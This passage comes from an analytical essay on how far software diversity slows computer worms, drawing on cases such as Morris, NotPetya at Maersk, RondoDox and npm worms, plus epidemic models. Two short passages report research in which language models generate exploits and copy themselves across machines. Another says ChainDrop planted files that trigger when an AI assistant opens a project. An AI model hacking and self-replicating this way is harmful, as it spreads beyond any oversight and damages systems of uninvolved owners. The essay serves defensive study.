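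Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from a television interview in which MIT staff estimated that it had reached 10% of the 2,000 machines on their campus. Reporters applied the same percentage to the whole internet. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Orman puts the share at at least one computer in 20, or about 3,000. Even by the higher estimate, nine machines in ten were not infected, but diversity doesn't explain all of them. Some had strong passwords and a repaired mail program, and owners had disconnected others from the network.

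Eichin and Rochlis nevertheless listed "Diversity is good" among the lessons of the outbreak, eight years before Stephanie Forrest's work on computer monocultures. They wrote that the worm attacked the internet's most widespread operating system and its two most popular machine types, but most of the machines on the network "were never in danger". They compared this to genetic diversity in biology and concluded that a wider variety of implementations is "probably good, not bad".

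That seems right for this worm, since three vectors and two versions did not get it beyond the Berkeley family of Unix. But this limit was partly a result of where Morris stopped working. He could have extended the worm's reach without any new idea, by writing a Sun version of the finger attack or adding a third ready-made copy.

### The worm that attacked Windows from Solaris

In May 2001, four months before Nimda, a worm called sadmind/IIS attacked two very different operating systems. CERT/CC (2001) reported that it got into machines running Solaris, Sun's later version of Unix, through a two-year-old flaw in sadmind, a program for remote administration. It then installed tools that attacked other Solaris machines and defaced Windows servers running IIS through a seven-month-old directory traversal flaw. By the end of the month, CERT/CC had reports of more than 500 infected Solaris machines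 and more than 6,000 defaced Windows servers.

The Windows servers do not appear to have passed the worm on. The CERT/CC advisory names only Solaris machines as the source of further attacks and describes altered web pages as the damage on Windows. In *sadmind/IIS Worm*, a message sent to a security mailing list on the day of the advisory, Russell (2001) also wrote that the worm spread on Solaris and then tried to deface IIS servers. A log in the advisory shows that on one Windows server the worm listed a folder, copied the Windows command interpreter to a file called root.exe, and used that copy to write a new home page. None of these commands transferred the worm. CERT/CC based its description on a preliminary analysis, but the log, the reported damage and Russell's summary are consistent.

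The sadmind/IIS worm could break into Windows servers but could not run on them. It attacked them from infected Solaris machines, so patching every Solaris machine would have prevented those attacks, while patching every Windows server would not have affected the worm's spread among Solaris machines.

The difference between Solaris and Windows prevented a chain of infections through Windows, as Geer wanted diversity to do, but it did not protect the 6,000 owners whose websites the worm defaced from Solaris machines. A firm with one neglected Solaris machine among its Windows servers was worse off than a firm with Windows alone, because the Solaris machine could attack the servers from inside the firewall. This illustrates Schneier's point that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

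The damage also outlasted the worm, which could run only on Solaris, because the root.exe files it left were among the back doors that Nimda, a Windows-only worm, later tried.

### Dozens of exploits for dozens of brands

Attackers now use far more exploits than any of these worms carried, mostly against routers, video recorders and security cameras. The best-documented case is RondoDox, a botnet, which is a group of infected machines controlled by one operator. In *RondoDox Botnet*, Godinho tracked it for the security company Bitsight using honeypots, decoy machines that record the attacks they receive. Between May 25, 2025 and February 16, 2026, the honeypots recorded exploits for 174 flaws, with as many as 49 in a single day.

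Trend Micro's *RondoDox*, from October 2025, covers an earlier stage and lists 56 flaws in the products of more than 30 vendors. Nine are in D-Link products, while many of the other vendors appear only once. As the argument for diversity predicts, the operators needed roughly one exploit per product, but they were able to obtain them.

The list also shows why the variety of hardware hindered RondoDox so little. Fifty of the 56 flaws are command injections, in which a device takes text from an outsider and passes it to its own command interpreter. The Morris worm's mail attack worked in much the same way. A text command doesn't depend on the type of processor, and randomizing the memory layout doesn't stop it. Once inside, RondoDox runs a script that downloads versions of the malware for 18 processor types, one after another, until one works, as the Morris worm did with versions for two.

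However, RondoDox is not a worm, because the devices it infects do not search for new victims. Godinho contrasts it with Mirai, an older botnet whose infected devices do. The RondoDox attacks came from 16 internet addresses, all at commercial hosting companies. Another 16 addresses, most of which probably belonged to hijacked home connections, supplied the malware for download. Infected devices flood other networks with traffic on command and mine cryptocurrency.

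The distinction matters for diversity because a machine that resists a worm also protects the machines it would have attacked next. RondoDox, by contrast, tries its exploits directly on every device it can reach from the internet, so an immune router doesn't protect a nearby camera. Differences between devices therefore protect only those for which the operators have no working exploit.

Like the Morris worm, RondoDox also stayed within one family of operating systems, although it spread across different vendors, products and processors. The script and the programs it downloads are for Linux, which runs on most such devices across many brands.

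A more recent example, ClingSTUN, does seem to spread by itself. Arghire (2026), in *Linux Backdoor Abuses STUN Protocol, Exploits Dozens of Flaws*, reports that it contains exploits for self-propagation. Waqas (2026), in *Hackers Exploit 24 IoT Vulnerabilities to Install ClingSTUN Linux Backdoor*, counts 24 flaws and says the attackers use infected devices to relay their traffic. That makes ClingSTUN a multi-vector worm with several times as many exploits as Nimda, but it too runs only on Linux.

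### Malware for both Windows and Linux

Attackers do write malware for both Windows and Linux. Cisco Talos describes SPECTRE, an implant that a hacking group uses on both systems. An implant gives intruders lasting control of a machine but, unlike a worm, need not spread by itself. SPECTRE is evidence that a capable group can maintain two versions of the same program, which is the second of the two problems.

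At least one worm has crossed between operating systems. Sysrv, which appeared in December 2020, had Windows and Linux versions and used infected servers to mine cryptocurrency. It got in through weak passwords and through flaws in server programs that businesses run on either system, which is another example of the shared-application problem. It did far less damage than NotPetya.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a worm that carried no fixed list of exploits. The worm uses an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run, to examine each machine it finds and generate an attack for that machine. It runs the model on computers it has already taken over, so it needs no account with an AI company, and further infections cost the attacker nothing.

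*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results of 15 seven-day runs on a test network of 33 machines, a mixture of Linux, Windows and small connected devices. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of infection was seven generations. The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

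The researchers made the network vulnerable on purpose, so the 62% average doesn't predict what would happen at a real company. It also doesn't show how evenly the infections were spread across the three kinds of machine. The experiment does show that a single worm can spread through a mixed network without anyone preparing an exploit for each platform in advance. In an average run, though, the worm got into two or three machines without copying itself to them, so gaining access to a machine didn't guarantee that it could run there. Patching, isolating machines and canceling stolen credentials also still blocked its path.

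*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, exploiting a different flaw at each step. The targets were simple, but their different flaws should have stopped a worm with a single exploit at the first machine.

### How much did the differences slow attackers down?

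Whether a worm can cross between operating systems depends more on the vector than on the number of platforms. An exploit that injects machine code, as the finger attack did, is tied to one processor and often to one version of one program, but text commands and passwords don't have those limits. Defenders who judge their protection by counting operating systems will therefore overestimate it if the machines share an application or accept the same logins.

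RondoDox gives some idea of how much work an attacker must do to use many different exploits. Its operators took almost five months to get from their first attempt to their peak of 49 exploits in a day. The first attempt lasted only 12 minutes because they had put the attack in the wrong format, and they did not try again for ten days. Another exploit could never have worked, because the flaw it targets is open only to requests that are not labeled as coming from an ordinary web browser, and RondoDox labels all of its requests as coming from one. Of the 174 exploits, 84 appeared on only one day, and Godinho suspects that the operators tried them out and dropped those that brought in too few devices.

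In January 2026 the operators abandoned the broad approach and cut the number of exploits in use from around 40 to two. One of the two was for React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, which they had added three days after the flaw was disclosed. Godinho thinks they now prefer a few recent flaws that can bring in more machines. If so, these attackers had dozens of exploits for a diverse population and still found it more profitable to look for a monoculture. That supports Geer's view of what attackers want, but it is much weaker support for the idea that diversity keeps them out, since they had already spent months attacking the diverse population.

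Famous outbreaks are a poor sample for judging how well differences between machines stop worms. Worms become famous by spreading, and few people would record one that died out after ten machines because the next ran different software. Histories of successful worms therefore make these differences look easier to overcome than they are. The sample is also biased in the other direction. When one system runs on most of the world's desktops, a worm's author can infect millions of machines without writing a second version, so famous worms for two operating systems may be scarce more because authors didn't need them than because they couldn't write them. Honeypot records such as Bitsight's are better in that they include failed attacks, but they count attempts against decoys, so they can't show what share of real machines escaped because they were different.

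## Why do passwords and trusted connections get around software diversity?

A password works on any machine that accepts it, whatever software the machine runs, while an exploit needs the particular software it targets. The Morris worm could sign in to Sun workstations that its finger attack could not compromise, and NotPetya could spread to machines already patched against its exploits. Software diversity does not stop a worm that uses passwords, and under some conditions it helps the worm spread.

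### Three classes of attack

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to run virtually the same versions of one operating system and one set of applications on all its new desktop computers. Because this would create a monoculture, its information office asked for a workshop on the risks. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions that Fred Schneider and Ken Birman, computer scientists at Cornell University, drew from the workshop. (Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, is a different person.) Schneider and Birman divided attacks into three classes, according to who introduced the weakness.

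| Class | Who introduced the weakness | Example | Effect of one standard setup | Effect of varied software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | The administrator or user who set up the machine | Nimda copying itself into a folder that anyone could write to | Helps, because experts can check it thoroughly | Hurts, because there are more setups to get right |
| Technology attack | The maker of the software | Conficker using the MS08-067 flaw | Hurts, because every machine has the flaw | Helps |
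| Trust attack | The designer of the network | NotPetya signing in with an administrator's stolen login | No help by itself | Can hurt, because the intruder has more ways in |

Birman and Schneider argued for a single standard setup because computers are hard to configure safely. A few experts can do it well once, and everyone else can copy the result. If every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly misconfigure one. They believed that most attacks at the time used such mistakes, but they had no data and suggested that the National Security Agency could check. Microsoft later counted Conficker detections in businesses and found that most involved weak or stolen passwords. This fits their belief, though it covers only one worm.

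Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, expected that once the Air Force had removed the configuration mistakes, attackers would turn to flaws in the code, to which a uniform fleet is most exposed. They therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with its plan but to move quickly from Windows XP to Vista, whose randomized memory layout would add variety without adding a second product to maintain. They called this combination "a very sensible defense".

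The workshop discussed three limits of randomization. An attack on a randomized program typically stops after two to four instructions, but the program crashes, so an attacker who can't take over a service may still be able to shut it down. The memory record left by a crash may also reveal the secret layout. The methods of the time did not cover interpreted programs, which another program reads and carries out step by step.

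Varied software can backfire because of trust attacks. Organizations often group machines into what Birman and Schneider call an enclave, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. An intruder who takes over any member can use that trust to attack the rest. If the members run different software, the intruder can look for flaws in all of it and enter through the weakest machine.

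Suppose the Windows machines, the Macs and the Linux web server in the example office all accept the same administrator's login, and the administrator has recently signed in to each one. A flaw in any of the three systems could then let an intruder take over all ten machines. If all ten ran Windows, the intruder would need a flaw in Windows specifically.

This argument is sound, but it depends on the shared login. If each system had its own administrator account, and nobody used one system to manage another, a flaw in macOS would expose only the two Macs. So Birman and Schneider did not advise against diversity. They told the Air Force to redesign its enclaves so that membership alone gave a machine few rights, and warned that there was no ready-made defense against trust attacks.

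### Why a valid login works on any software

Unlike an exploit, a login uses an intended feature of the software. The machine checks the password or token and, if it is valid, lets the user do whatever the account permits. Access therefore depends on whether the machine accepts the credential and what rights the account has there, not on which software the machine runs.

Many firms deliberately make one credential work almost everywhere. They keep accounts in a central directory, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, so that employees need only one password and administrators can manage every computer from one place. Macs and Linux servers can use the same directory. A firm with three operating systems may therefore be no safer than a firm with one if an attacker steals the right administrator's password.

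A worm that signs in to a Mac still needs a copy of itself that runs there. An attacker who only wants to destroy data may not need any malware, as the attack on the medical technology company Stryker on March 11, 2026 showed. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), citing a source familiar with the attack, reported that the intruders appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a service for managing employees' computers and phones, to send an erase command to every connected device. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* adds that the attackers had taken over administrator accounts and created new ones, and that investigators found no malware. According to Neita's *Stryker Incident Advisory*, the commands reached Windows, macOS and mobile devices at the same time. The security company SOCRadar cites a press figure of nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, but cautions that Stryker has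 not confirmed the full sequence of events.

This is a clear case of one set of administrator rights defeating differences between operating systems, although it was not a worm, because no device infected another. Neita notes that Stryker's connected medical devices and patient-facing systems kept working. Intune can erase only devices enrolled in it, so these systems probably survived because Intune did not manage them, whatever software they ran.

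### Standards and updates that different products share

Competing products also have to follow common standards to exchange data. Birman and Schneider regard every successful standard, such as JavaScript, as a kind of monoculture. A flaw in how one browser runs JavaScript doesn't endanger users of another, but if the standard itself lets a web page do something dangerous, every browser that follows it will allow the same thing, and varying the browsers' code won't help. They thought this threat could eventually exceed the one from the Windows monoculture, because standards cross platforms.

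Switching to unusual products does not remove this dependency. Bruce Schneier points out that anyone who wants to communicate has to use the internet's basic protocols and common formats such as HTML and PDF. A computer that differed too much from the others could not be on the internet.

Different systems can also depend on the same underlying program. A virtual machine manager lets one physical computer act as several servers, which may run different operating systems. Birman and Schneider warned that whoever takes over the manager controls every server it hosts.

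Software updates are another shared dependency. The accounting program that brought NotPetya into Ukrainian firms reached only Windows machines, but some update channels supply code to Windows, Mac and Linux computers. An attacker who controls such a channel doesn't need a flaw in any of the three operating systems.

### Schneier's second thoughts

In 2006, three years after *CyberInsecurity*, Schneier told eWeek that the risk from monoculture had grown. By 2010 he thought that he and his co-authors had overestimated the benefits of diversity. Among his reasons were that machines with the same operating system already differ in their settings and surroundings, and that a second system takes money and expertise. He conceded that adding one would not double the cost, since some skills overlap, but a firm that uses one system throughout gets more security from each expert it employs.

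His other reason was that a firm gets very little variety from two operating systems or three brands of router. South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of kinds of potato, and by that standard, Schneier wrote, "two is little better than one". The comparison is fair if the attacker can easily get a second exploit, but a second system can help a lot against an attacker who has only one. A firm that ran half its computers on Linux would not have lost that half to NotPetya.

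Schneier concluded that owners should put most of their effort into protecting the systems they have. He compared computer networks to birds, which lay few eggs and guard them, rather than to lobsters, which lay thousands and abandon them.

His point about settings and surroundings also supports a broader idea of diversity. He explained that the Storm worm had missed most of its possible victims because some had updated antivirus software and others were in locked-down networks. If these differences in how people run their machines count as diversity, so do separate credentials. When two firms have identical Windows PCs, the same exploit can work at both, but a password stolen from one should not work at the other.

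This kind of diversity also avoids much of the cost that worried Schneier. A firm can run Windows everywhere, with one team of experts, and still give its offices in Denmark and Ukraine separate administrator accounts. But if the same person uses both accounts from one PC, a worm on that PC can steal both. Separate accounts also don't stop an exploit for a flaw in software that both offices run, so they supplement software diversity rather than replace it.

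### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Separate credentials are not always enough to stop a worm. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the largest public collection of JavaScript packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into their own software. Thousands of people maintain these packages, each with their own account, and their employers are mostly unconnected.

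*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a worm that spread using stolen credentials. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's machine for credentials. It then signed in to npm as that developer, added its code to other packages and published them as new versions. Anyone who installed one of those versions could become the next victim. The packages let the worm move between separate accounts and collect new credentials from each victim.

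It also posted the stolen credentials in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on September 16, including several from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later CISA put the number at more than 500. CyberScoop reported that a second wave in November infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 GitHub repositories in under 24 hours.

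Several successors followed in 2026. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, traced one of the May waves, which the attackers called Mini Shai-Hulud, to a setup mistake rather than a stolen credential. TanStack, a JavaScript project, had configured its automatic release process in a way that let an outsider who proposed a code change write to a store of temporary files, which the project later used to build an official release. The worm then took credentials from the build machine's memory. In Birman and Schneider's terms, a configuration attack had made a trust attack possible.

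Security researchers at Unit 42 note that the May packages were the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The signature was genuine because the attackers had used the project's own release process. Somebody has also published Mini Shai-Hulud's source code, so other competent attackers can reuse it.

The largest known successor, ChainDrop, began on August 4, 2026 with the account of one maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library. Microsoft found it in more than 400 packages from otherwise unrelated publishers. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports a higher count from the company Aikido, at least 868 packages in 1,381 versions. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, puts the combined installs of the first 430 or so packages at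 two billion a month. That total covers every version of those packages and includes repeated installs by automated systems. None of these figures measures how many machines ran the worm.

ChainDrop also did not need a separate version for each operating system, the requirement that had kept earlier worms on one. It is written in JavaScript and uses Bun, a legitimate program that runs JavaScript on Windows, macOS and Linux. As a second vector, ChainDrop used stolen GitHub credentials to add files to other projects. These files could start the worm when a developer opened the project in the editor Visual Studio Code or used Anthropic's AI assistant Claude on it.

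Worms then began to cross between programming languages. In September, Antipov (2026) reported in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that one worm had struck npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python, at the same time. It started when somebody ran the infected code, not when they installed it. In October, a Shai-Hulud variant turned up in the official package of the company Tensorlake. Antipov (2026) warned in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* that canceling a stolen key could make that worm destroy files. Trent (2026) writes in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such worms went "from novel to ordinary" during the year.

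### What limits the spread

Because these worms act with the rights of the accounts they steal, the most direct defense is to reduce those rights. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program should have only the access its work requires. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that ChainDrop could infect every package that the keyv maintainer had permission to publish. A token valid for only one package would have let the worm infect only that package. ChainDrop also checked whether each token could publish without a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. Requiring that proof makes a stolen token much less useful.

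Developers can also protect themselves by waiting before they install a new version. Microsoft recommends an npm setting that rejects versions below a minimum age, which gives others time to discover the worm. But the setting may delay real security patches too.

Inside a company, the usual measures are separate administrator accounts, least privilege, network segmentation and offline copies. NotPetya's attack on the Danish shipping company Maersk shows what each can do.

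Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces Maersk's NotPetya infection to a server in the company's Ukrainian office, which installed the infected accounting update on June 22. An administrator signed in to that server on June 26, and NotPetya used the login the next day. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that the login belonged to a domain administrator, whose rights extended across the company's Windows network. The administrator had signed in only to take an inventory of the server.

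According to Banks, NotPetya infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers at Maersk in seven minutes. The server count can't be right if, as he also said, Maersk had 6,200 servers and lost about 3,500. But the damage was clearly extensive. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

Banks says that Maersk had installed the patch against EternalBlue. Gavin Ashton, who also worked at Maersk at the time, seems less sure, since he has written that patching "would absolutely have helped". But they agree that the main cause was Maersk's management of privileged access. Ashton calls this "the fundamental risk we had failed to address" in a passage that the Polish security site Sekurak quotes.

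If the administrator had used a separate account that was valid only on the Ukrainian server, NotPetya could not have used it anywhere else. Microsoft also advises firms to give administrators dedicated, secure workstations, so that their most powerful logins are never in the memory of an ordinary machine.

Banks would have gone further and abolished permanent administrator rights. At his earlier job in the payments industry, employees had to request these rights for each task and lost them afterward. He guesses that with this system, NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 of Maersk's machines instead of 55,000. Nobody can test his estimate, but it fits NCC Group's experiment, in which stolen credentials accounted for nearly all the infections.

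Network segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only certain connections between them. In the example office, the firm could let its PCs connect to the file server but not to one another. An infected PC could then still attack the server, but it could not attack the other PCs directly. Ashton thought segmentation would have slowed NotPetya at Maersk but did not consider its absence the main failure. That seems right, because administrators need connections between the parts, and a worm with an administrator's login can use those connections too.

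After the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026) recommended requiring a second administrator's approval before anyone can erase devices, so that an attacker needs two credentials instead of one. It recommended the same approval for changes to administrators' roles, because otherwise an attacker with one administrator account might be able to create the second.

### The server that survived

Maersk's recovery depended on its Active Directory servers, which numbered 150 according to The Cipher Brief. Such servers constantly copy one another's data, so losing one does little harm. But they all ran the same software and were all online, and Maersk had no separate backup of them. NotPetya ruined every one it could reach.

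One server survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Two Maersk executives say it was in Lagos, Nigeria. The Cipher Brief places it in Ghana, but the executives are more likely to know. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, Banks says the power cut lasted 48 hours. A local administrator removed the server's hard drive, and the company's jet flew it out of Nigeria. Maersk then rebuilt its network from the copy on that drive.

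The server survived because it was disconnected, not because it ran different software. It ran Active Directory like the others, and NotPetya would presumably have destroyed it too if the power had been on. It was useful because it held the same data as the servers Maersk had lost. Identical copies do share a weakness, as Geer said, but a worm can't exploit it on a machine it can't reach.

Different software did save other parts of Maersk. Banks says that NotPetya did not infect the company's Linux machines, mainframes or storage network, so its backups of other data survived, but the index to those backups was on an infected Windows server. Maersk needed both kinds of protection but had planned neither for this purpose.

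Accounts differ on how much the Lagos server mattered. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Andy Powell, Maersk's security chief, calls it the only reason the company could recover, but Banks estimates that it shortened the recovery by up to four weeks. Both men now distrust backups that stay connected to the network.

An offline backup doesn't slow a worm, and it has to be older than the infection to be clean. The infected accounting update was on Maersk's Ukrainian server for five days before NotPetya struck, so a backup of that server from those days would have included the update.

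## How much does diversity help when the attacker has several vectors?

Host diversity still limits the damage from a worm that carries both exploits and passwords, but it can't protect machines that accept a password the attacker already has. Such a worm can also spread when neither vector would be enough alone, as a short calculation shows.

### The reachable share

Suppose a network runs *N* software variants (operating systems, applications or versions), each on an equal share of the machines and each with its own flaw. An attacker with exploits for *m* of the variants can infect *m*/*N* of the machines. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012) give a more general version in *Software diversity: Security, Entropy and Game Theory*. If each machine has *k* of *V* possible flaws, and every flaw is equally common, one exploit works on *k*/*V* of the machines.

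Now suppose that the attacker also has passwords that a fraction *c* of the machines accept, whichever variant they run. A machine is safe only if the attacker has no exploit for its variant and it also rejects the passwords. The safe share is (1 − *m*/*N*)(1 − *c*), so the reachable share is:

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)(1 − *c*)

With ten variants, an attacker who has one exploit and passwords that work on 15% of machines (*c* = 0.15) can reach 23.5% of the machines. With a thousand variants, the attacker can still reach 15.1%, because the passwords work regardless of which variant a machine runs. If every machine accepts the same administrator's login, *c* is 1 and the attacker can reach all of them, however many variants there are.

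Real variants are rarely equally common, and an attacker will usually start with the most common one. Neti and colleagues use market shares from 2011, when Windows ran on 91% of desktop computers and two other systems had 6% and 3%. One exploit for a flaw in all Windows versions would have reached 91% of the machines, and a second exploit would have added at most six percentage points. They measure this imbalance with "diversity numbers" from ecology, one of which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Three equally common systems score 3, but the operating systems of 2011 score only 1.2. The three main browsers, with shares of 56%, 23% and 21%, score 2.4.

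Neti and colleagues also use game theory to ask whether owners would correct the imbalance themselves. In their simplest case, two owners share a flaw that attackers have just exploited, and each can stay or switch. If both switch, they share a flaw again. Suppose switching costs half as much as sharing a flaw. In the equilibrium where both owners choose at random, each stays with 75% probability, so more than half the time neither switches. They conclude that somebody has to coordinate the choices, and that each computer's software would need to behave differently from every other's for diversity to work well. Even software that diverse would leave the password share unchanged.

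### A worked example

Whether a worm spreads depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected machine causes early in an outbreak. Suppose this number would be 5 if the worm could reach every machine. If the worm picks its targets at random and can reach only a tenth of them, nine in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded now fail, and the reproduction number drops to 0.5. Each infected machine then infects fewer than one other on average before somebody cleans it, so the outbreak dies out.

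If the reproduction number *R* is above 1, the standard equation for the final size of an epidemic is *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), where *z* is the fraction of reachable machines that the worm eventually infects. The table applies it to a network with ten equally common variants and passwords that work on 15% of machines.

| Exploits | Reachable, exploits only | *R* | All machines infected | Reachable, with passwords | *R* | All machines infected |
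|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | dies out | 15% | 0.75 | dies out |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5 | dies out | 23.5% | 1.175 | 7% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.0 | dies out | 32% | 1.6 | 21% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.5 | 17% | 40.5% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 45% | 57.5% | 2.9 | 54% |
| 10 | 100% | 5.0 | 99% | 100% | 5.0 | 99% |

A worm with only one exploit or only the passwords dies out, but a worm with both can spread. It can reach 23.5% of the machines and eventually infects 28% of those, or about 7% of the network. If the worm starts on a single machine and each infection happens by independent chance, it has only about a 28% chance of taking off.

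In a monoculture, the same worm would infect 99% of the machines with its exploit alone. Diversity prevents most of the damage in this example, although it fails to stop the worm. That supports Geer's view that diversity is worth having against a worm like Nimda, but not the stronger claim that it is "the only answer". If the firm reduced the share of machines with weak passwords from 15% to 10%, the reproduction number would fall to 0.95 and the worm would die out. If the firm changed only the software, it would need 17 variants instead of ten to get the reproduction number down to 1. If more than 20% of the machines had weak passwords, no number of variants would be enough.

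### Where the example is fragile

The results depend heavily on the assumed reproduction number of 5, which means a worm must be able to reach more than 20% of machines to cause an outbreak. A value of 5 may be reasonable for a worm that searches the internet for victims while owners gradually clean their machines. Inside one company, an infected machine may be able to attack every other machine before anybody reacts, as the copy of NotPetya did in NCC Group's test. If each infected machine could infect 50 others in a fully reachable network, the threshold would be only 2%. The worm with one exploit would then infect almost all of the 10% it can reach, and the worm with both vectors almost all of the 23.5%. In such a fast outbreak, diversity protects only the machines that no vector can reach and no longer protects others by breaking the chain of infection.

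The formula also assumes that weak passwords are equally common on every variant. This matters because a second vector helps the worm only on machines that the first cannot infect. If every machine with the exploitable variant also had a weak password, the exploit would add nothing, the reachable share would stay at 15%, and the worm would die out. If none did, the reachable share would be 25% and the reproduction number would be 1.25.

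Weak passwords may also cluster. Suppose they are all in a few large offices where every machine has one, and the worm aims half of its attempts at its own office, much as Nimda aimed half of its scans at nearby addresses. An infected machine in such an office causes 2.5 new infections there and another 0.375 through random attempts elsewhere. The reproduction number for passwords alone is therefore about 2.9 instead of 0.75. The worm still cannot infect more than 15% of all machines, but it can now spread among them without any exploit. *Optimal Patching in Clustered Malware Epidemics* (2014) notes that a worm can find new victims faster by restricting its search to blocks of addresses. A network-wide average can therefore hide offices where an outbreak would grow quickly.

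Other assumptions make the example too pessimistic. It treats every machine with an exploitable variant as open to attack, but some will have a patch or a strict firewall. This effect can be large. By Schneier's figures, the Storm worm infected at most about 1% of its possible victims. If only half of the machines with a given variant are open, the exploit's share in the formula is half of *m*/*N*. The 99% figure for a monoculture is also a worst case.

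The number of exploits may not stay fixed either. *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks* (Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2020) models an attacker who learns about flaws in other software from each machine taken over. Once the attacker knows a package's flaws, every attack on it succeeds. Until then, the chance of success depends on how severe those flaws are. In the formula, *m* then rises during the outbreak, so a worm that starts below the threshold may cross it if it survives long enough. The AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues built is an extreme case, because it generates an attack for each machine it finds.

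Finally, the formula assumes that each variant needs its own exploit. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* instead calculates the threshold for a network in which different products share some flaws, so one exploit can work against several variants.

### Conficker's first day

Conficker offers real data on how a worm benefits from attacking both nearby and distant machines. *Hybrid Epidemics* (Zhang, Zhou and Chain, 2014) modeled the worm's first day, November 21, 2008, using recordings from the network telescope that Aben also studied. It identified 430,135 infected addresses in 92,267 subnets of 256 neighboring addresses each. Conficker A had only one vector, so the model is evidence about combining target ranges but not about combining ways to break in.

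An infected machine could scan random addresses across the internet, its own subnet or ten neighboring subnets. Zhang, Zhou and Chain estimated that 89% of its scans went to random addresses but produced only 16% of new infections. About 61% of new infections occurred in subnets that already had an infected machine, and the remaining 23% or so in neighboring subnets. They explain that nearby scans succeeded so often because computers in the same subnet tend to be similar and so have the same flaws.

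For these percentages, the model attributed any new infection in a subnet that already contained an infected machine to local scanning, even though a random scan from elsewhere could have caused it. This probably overstates the role of local scanning somewhat.

In a simulation of 100,000 subnets, each with five vulnerable machines, a worm did not cause an outbreak when it scanned only at random or only within the local subnet. A worm that used random scanning 80% of the time and local scanning 20% of the time caused a large, fast outbreak. The most contagious mix was 40% random, 20% local and 40% neighboring.

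The estimates from the first day show why the mixture works. An infected machine sent about 82 scans every ten minutes and remained active for 156 minutes on average, for a total of roughly 1,290 scans. The error in Conficker's random number generator limited its random scans to about a billion addresses, of which one in 2,500 belonged to a vulnerable machine. An infected machine that used only random scans would find about 0.52 new victims, too few to sustain an outbreak. If it used a fifth of those scans to search its own subnet instead, it would find only 0.41 victims elsewhere. But if local scanning infected all five vulnerable machines in the subnet, the five together would find about two victims in other subnets, enough for the outbreak to grow.

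The example with clustered passwords shows the same effect. A worm can have a low success rate across the whole internet and still spread widely if each distant success gives it access to a group of similar machines. This suggests that where variants are placed matters as well as how many there are. Ten variants protect less if each fills whole offices than if neighboring machines run different ones.

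The paper's conclusion that Conficker "would have vanished" if it had used only one range is too strong. In the paper's own simulation, scanning only neighboring subnets produced a large but very slow outbreak. Neighborhoods overlap, so the worm could eventually spread across the whole network.

The conclusion about random scanning is also doubtful, because the model's vulnerable population includes only the addresses that the telescope recorded as infected on the first day. At 1,290 scans per machine, random scanning alone would sustain an outbreak if the internet had more than about 830,000 vulnerable machines. Porras and colleagues later found Conficker A at 4.7 million addresses. That figure overstates the number of machines, but it makes it plausible that more than 830,000 were vulnerable. Local scanning certainly made Conficker spread faster, but the first day's data don't show that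 the worm needed it.

### Some entry or total loss?

Calculating the reachable share requires knowing the number of exploits, but a defender usually doesn't know which variants an attacker can exploit. If each variant independently has a 10% chance of being exploitable, a monoculture has a 10% chance of being entirely exploitable and is otherwise safe. A network with five equally common variants has a 41% chance that at least one is exploitable (1 − 0.9⁵), but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five are (0.1⁵).

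Diversity therefore makes some kind of break-in four times as likely and a complete loss 10,000 times less likely. In both networks, an average of 10% of the machines are open to exploits. This example supports both Schneier's claim that a mixed network is easier to break into and Geer's claim that it is harder to bring down completely.

Geer's cascade formula has the same form as the 41% calculation, with machines in place of variants. In a diverse network, it gives only the chance that an attacker gets into at least one machine, not the chance of losing them all.

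The effect of adding passwords is less obvious. The table below shows it for the earlier worm, with a reproduction number of 5 in a fully reachable network and passwords that work on 15% of machines. The average losses assume that every outbreak that can grow does.

| | Monoculture | Five variants |
|---|---|---|
| At least one variant exploitable | 10% | 41% |
| All variants exploitable | 10% | 0.001% |
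| Worm can spread, exploits only | 10% | 8% |
| Average share of machines lost, exploits only | 10% | 3% |
| Worm can spread, exploits and passwords | 10% | 41% |
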